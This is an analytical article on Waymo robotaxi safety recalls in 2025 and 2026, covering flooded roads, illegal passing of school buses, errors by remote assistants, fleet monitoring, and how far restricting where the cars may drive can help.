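On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that the flood swept this car away in San Antonio, though it gives the date as 21 April.

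The perception system had therefore worked at least in part, and the mistake lay in what the car did next. Waymo limits the defect to "higher speed roadways" without explaining why speed matters. One possible reason is that stopping in the lane is more dangerous where traffic is faster, so the planner may require stronger evidence about the water before it stops. Cameras and lidar also detect mainly the surface of muddy water, not its depth.

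A car that is too cautious about water obstructs traffic. In early May, a Waymo stopped at water on a road in Austin and blocked its lane, while human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. Stopping at every sheet of water would cause many such blockages, but a looser rule risks another car ending up in a river. To avoid both errors, the software has to estimate the water's depth, perhaps from the kerb, the map's record of the road surface or how high the water reaches on other cars' wheels.

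On the day of the event, Waymo excluded more conditions in which a car was likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. It used weather rules to limit when cars may drive and map changes to close certain roads to them. Neither measure changes how a car responds once it reaches water.

The interim remedy proved too narrow. About a month later, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, SFist (2026) reports. Waymo said in its 6 May filing that the final remedy was still in development. Five days later, NHTSA told the company to describe that remedy in an amended report (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). In November, Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) listed flooding among the things that autonomous vehicles in California had recently handled badly.

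Expansion seems to have exposed this existing weakness. San Antonio was not among the cities where Waymo offered driverless rides in December 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). But the recall covers the driverless fleet in every city, including systems dating back to March 2022. In the terms of ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a broken part, the weakness was an insufficiency and deep water on a fast road was its triggering condition. Storms flood roads in Phoenix too, so the failure could have happened there, but adding cities with frequent flash floods made it more likely.

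### School buses

In the school bus case, the evidence suggests that expansion to new cities was not the cause. All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, so the rule already applied when Waymo opened in Phoenix in 2020.

Waymo traced the failure to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes two features that worked badly together:

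1. The cars had long been designed to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.
2. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do.
3. A car that had stopped for a school bus could now conclude that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. It then drove on to clear the way, although the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

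The update went to the whole driverless fleet, including cars in cities where the evidence from earlier years was good. This is an example of the regression described earlier, in which a change to one part of the system undoes a correct response that depended on another part. Tests of prediction alone might have shown an improvement. Catching the fault required a test in which the bus stayed still long enough for the car to change its response.

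Engineers found the behaviour in October, and on 30 October the Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal schedule. All affected cars had it by 17 November. Waymo's Safety Board, which decides on recalls, reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and approved a recall on 2 December. Waymo reported no collisions.

But the Austin school district continued to record violations. It had counted 20 by 1 December and recorded four more on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The rate was about 1.3 a week from the start of school to 1 December, and about one per school week over the next six weeks, excluding two weeks for the holidays. The numbers are too small to show whether the fix helped, but it did not prevent all violations.

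An earlier complaint by the district is weaker evidence. On 20 November, the district told Waymo that five violations had occurred since 5 November. Cars were still receiving the new software until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars without it.

In its recall report, Waymo linked only 12 citations to the August release, all from 25 September to 14 November. Austin alone had recorded more than 12 violations by 14 November, so some of Austin's probably had other causes. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that schools in Atlanta counted nine violations from May 2025 to January 2026, a period that also begins months before the faulty release.

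The company and the district tried to solve the problem together. In early December, the district provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. Two or three more violations followed, according to an official cited in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A session like this can show how various warning lights look to the sensors, but it can't reproduce a multilane road at rush hour with other drivers ignoring the bus.

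On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This doesn't show that the rate rose, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the fix is much longer and the fleet may have driven more. Outsiders can't calculate the rate because NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

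Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation normally requires a camera or police officer to record the violation.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The immediate cause of the 12 January violation was different from the one in the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order changes, reported its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

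At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, a road with two lanes each way, a turning lane and no median. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo. The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, a person who advises the car but doesn't drive it. Another car passed before the assistant answered "No", and the Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

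To answer this question, the assistant needed only to see whether the bus's signals were on, not to know Texas law. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant answered wrongly. Shepardson (2026) of Reuters reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the Waymo sent the question because other cars were passing the bus. The NTSB gives the same order of events but does not state that one caused the other. If Reuters is right, the car checked a correct decision with the assistant because human drivers were breaking the law.

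A calculation with invented figures shows why a single answer is weak protection. Suppose the car is 95 percent sure that the signals are on, and assistants answer wrongly 1 percent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is:

0.95 · 0.01 / (0.95 · 0.01 + 0.05 · 0.99) = 16%

A car that drives on after every such "No" would pass an active school bus about one time in six, even though its assistants are 99 percent accurate. Requiring a second assistant to confirm the answer would cut the chance to about 0.2 percent if their errors were independent, but they might make the same mistake if both are looking at the same unclear video. The car could also wait until its own sensors showed that the signals were off. This might delay traffic unnecessarily for a minute or two, but passing an active bus may put a child in the car's path.

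Remote assistance matters more when a system enters a new domain, because unfamiliar scenes lead to more requests for help. It was also part of the June remedy for freeway roadworks. But even a quick answer might take five seconds, and a car at 65 mph travels 145 m in that time, so it has to slow down or avoid the closed lane before anyone can help.

The NTSB is also investigating an incident in which a Waymo passed a school bus in Austin on 25 March, Audacy reports. The safety researcher Phil Koopman estimated in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report would take 12 to 24 months. The investigation began in January 2026, so the probable cause may not be known until 2027 or early 2028.

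### Who noticed first

Waymo's filings outline how it monitors its vehicles in service. The company looks for unwanted events in its fleet, such as passing an extended stop arm, and checks whether they are becoming more frequent. Engineers then look for the cause. The Field Safety Committee can restrict driving or speed up a software release, and the Safety Board decides whether to hold a recall.

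It is unclear whether Waymo or the public first noticed the school bus problem. Waymo says its own monitoring found the earliest known event, on 22 September, but the company recognised its significance only later. On the same day, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped bus while children were getting off, and a local television station broadcast video of it before the end of the month. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened its investigation on 17 October because of that report. The agency knew of only one incident, but it judged that there had probably been others because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

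After the software fix, the Austin district supplied most of the public evidence. All 519 of its buses have cameras. Software selects possible violations, staff at the camera company BusPatrol filter them, and the district's police decide whether to send the vehicle's owner a citation. This check is independent of the car. If the car's software mistakes flashing lights for inactive ones, its log may record a legal pass, which a search for violations would miss, but the bus camera still records that the stop arm was out.

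The cameras may also explain why so much of the public record comes from Austin. The August software was also running in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, so a lack of citations there would not prove that those cars always stopped.

Waymo's committee met within a day of both the second group of freeway events in Phoenix and the group in the Bay Area, though the company hasn't published how it learned of them. Waymo had taken nine days after the first Phoenix event to hold a review, and five more cars or trips had gone wrong in the meantime. The flooded car was hard to overlook. In November, the DMV imposed its ban before Waymo announced a nationwide pause.

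Crash reports would have been a poor way to find these problems. Passing a school bus without hitting anyone produces no crash report and does not affect the injury rate that Waymo publishes. By contrast, when a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). California's new rules will help, because companies must give the DMV details of any incident within 72 hours, or 24 hours for serious cases, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

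Even a crash may take months to appear in a recall filing. On 8 May, a police officer directing traffic by hand stopped a Waymo at a junction. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer, and it moved off and hit another vehicle. Waymo installed a fix between mid-September and early November and filed the recall on 19 November, more than six months after the crash.

Many other operators have no comparable public record. Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes that California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November, according to Land Line. This probably reflects the size of Waymo's fleet more than the quality of its driving. An operator without a recall may have safer cars, or it may have fewer of them, drive where buses have no cameras, or report to an authority that keeps the details private. Waymo's long list of known failures is therefore no basis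 for ranking it below companies whose failures are not public.

### What scope restriction can do

Narrowing the conditions in which cars may drive is faster than fixing their software. Waymo restricted operations where flooding was a risk on the day of the event, while the school bus correction took 44 days to reach the first cars. Engineers also don't need to know the cause of a problem before restricting driving. For example, keeping cars off freeways prevents them from entering freeway roadworks, whatever made them do so.

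A partial restriction is harder because someone has to identify the dangerous conditions in advance. Suppose weather rules keep the cars parked for 90 percent of the hours when roads flood. A fleet that would otherwise meet 20 flooded roads a year would still meet two, using the same software that had previously driven into one. Waymo's first measures for floods and roadworks were partial, and neither prevented all further cases.

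California's new rules also let local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars during an incident, and cars already inside must leave, Sierra Daily News reports. This works for a fire that officials know about, but not for a hazard that a car encounters before anyone has reported it.

Restrictions can also move risk elsewhere. Because Waymo's cars are barred from freeways, they take surface streets, where human drivers have more fatal crashes per mile. Road workers are safer after the ban, but the effect on passengers and pedestrians depends on how often Waymo's cars crash on each type of road, and Waymo has not published a crash rate for freeways.

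Waymo's incentives also matter. Austin's school district asked the company to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until its cars obeyed the law, but Waymo refused. The pause would have prevented most of the later violations, but it would also have removed more than eight hours of service each school day, including both rush hours.

Waymo argued that its cars already did better around school buses than the human drivers who might replace them during a pause. Austin had issued more than 7,000 citations for passing its buses, compared with 24 for Waymo. The district countered that about 98 percent of drivers who received a citation did not get a second. Neither comparison is fair, because human drivers together cover far more miles in Austin than Waymo's fleet, which covers far more than any one driver. A fairer comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped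 bus, for Waymo and for human drivers on the same streets. Waymo has said that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so it should be able to calculate its own rate, but it has not published one.

In June, Waymo decided for itself that the restriction could end, and by the autumn its cars were entering closed lanes again. In California, it now has to satisfy the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles before they return to the freeways. In Phoenix, where the first cars drove past the ramp-closure signs, Waymo doesn't need a state permit to resume freeway driving and can again decide for itself unless a regulator intervenes.
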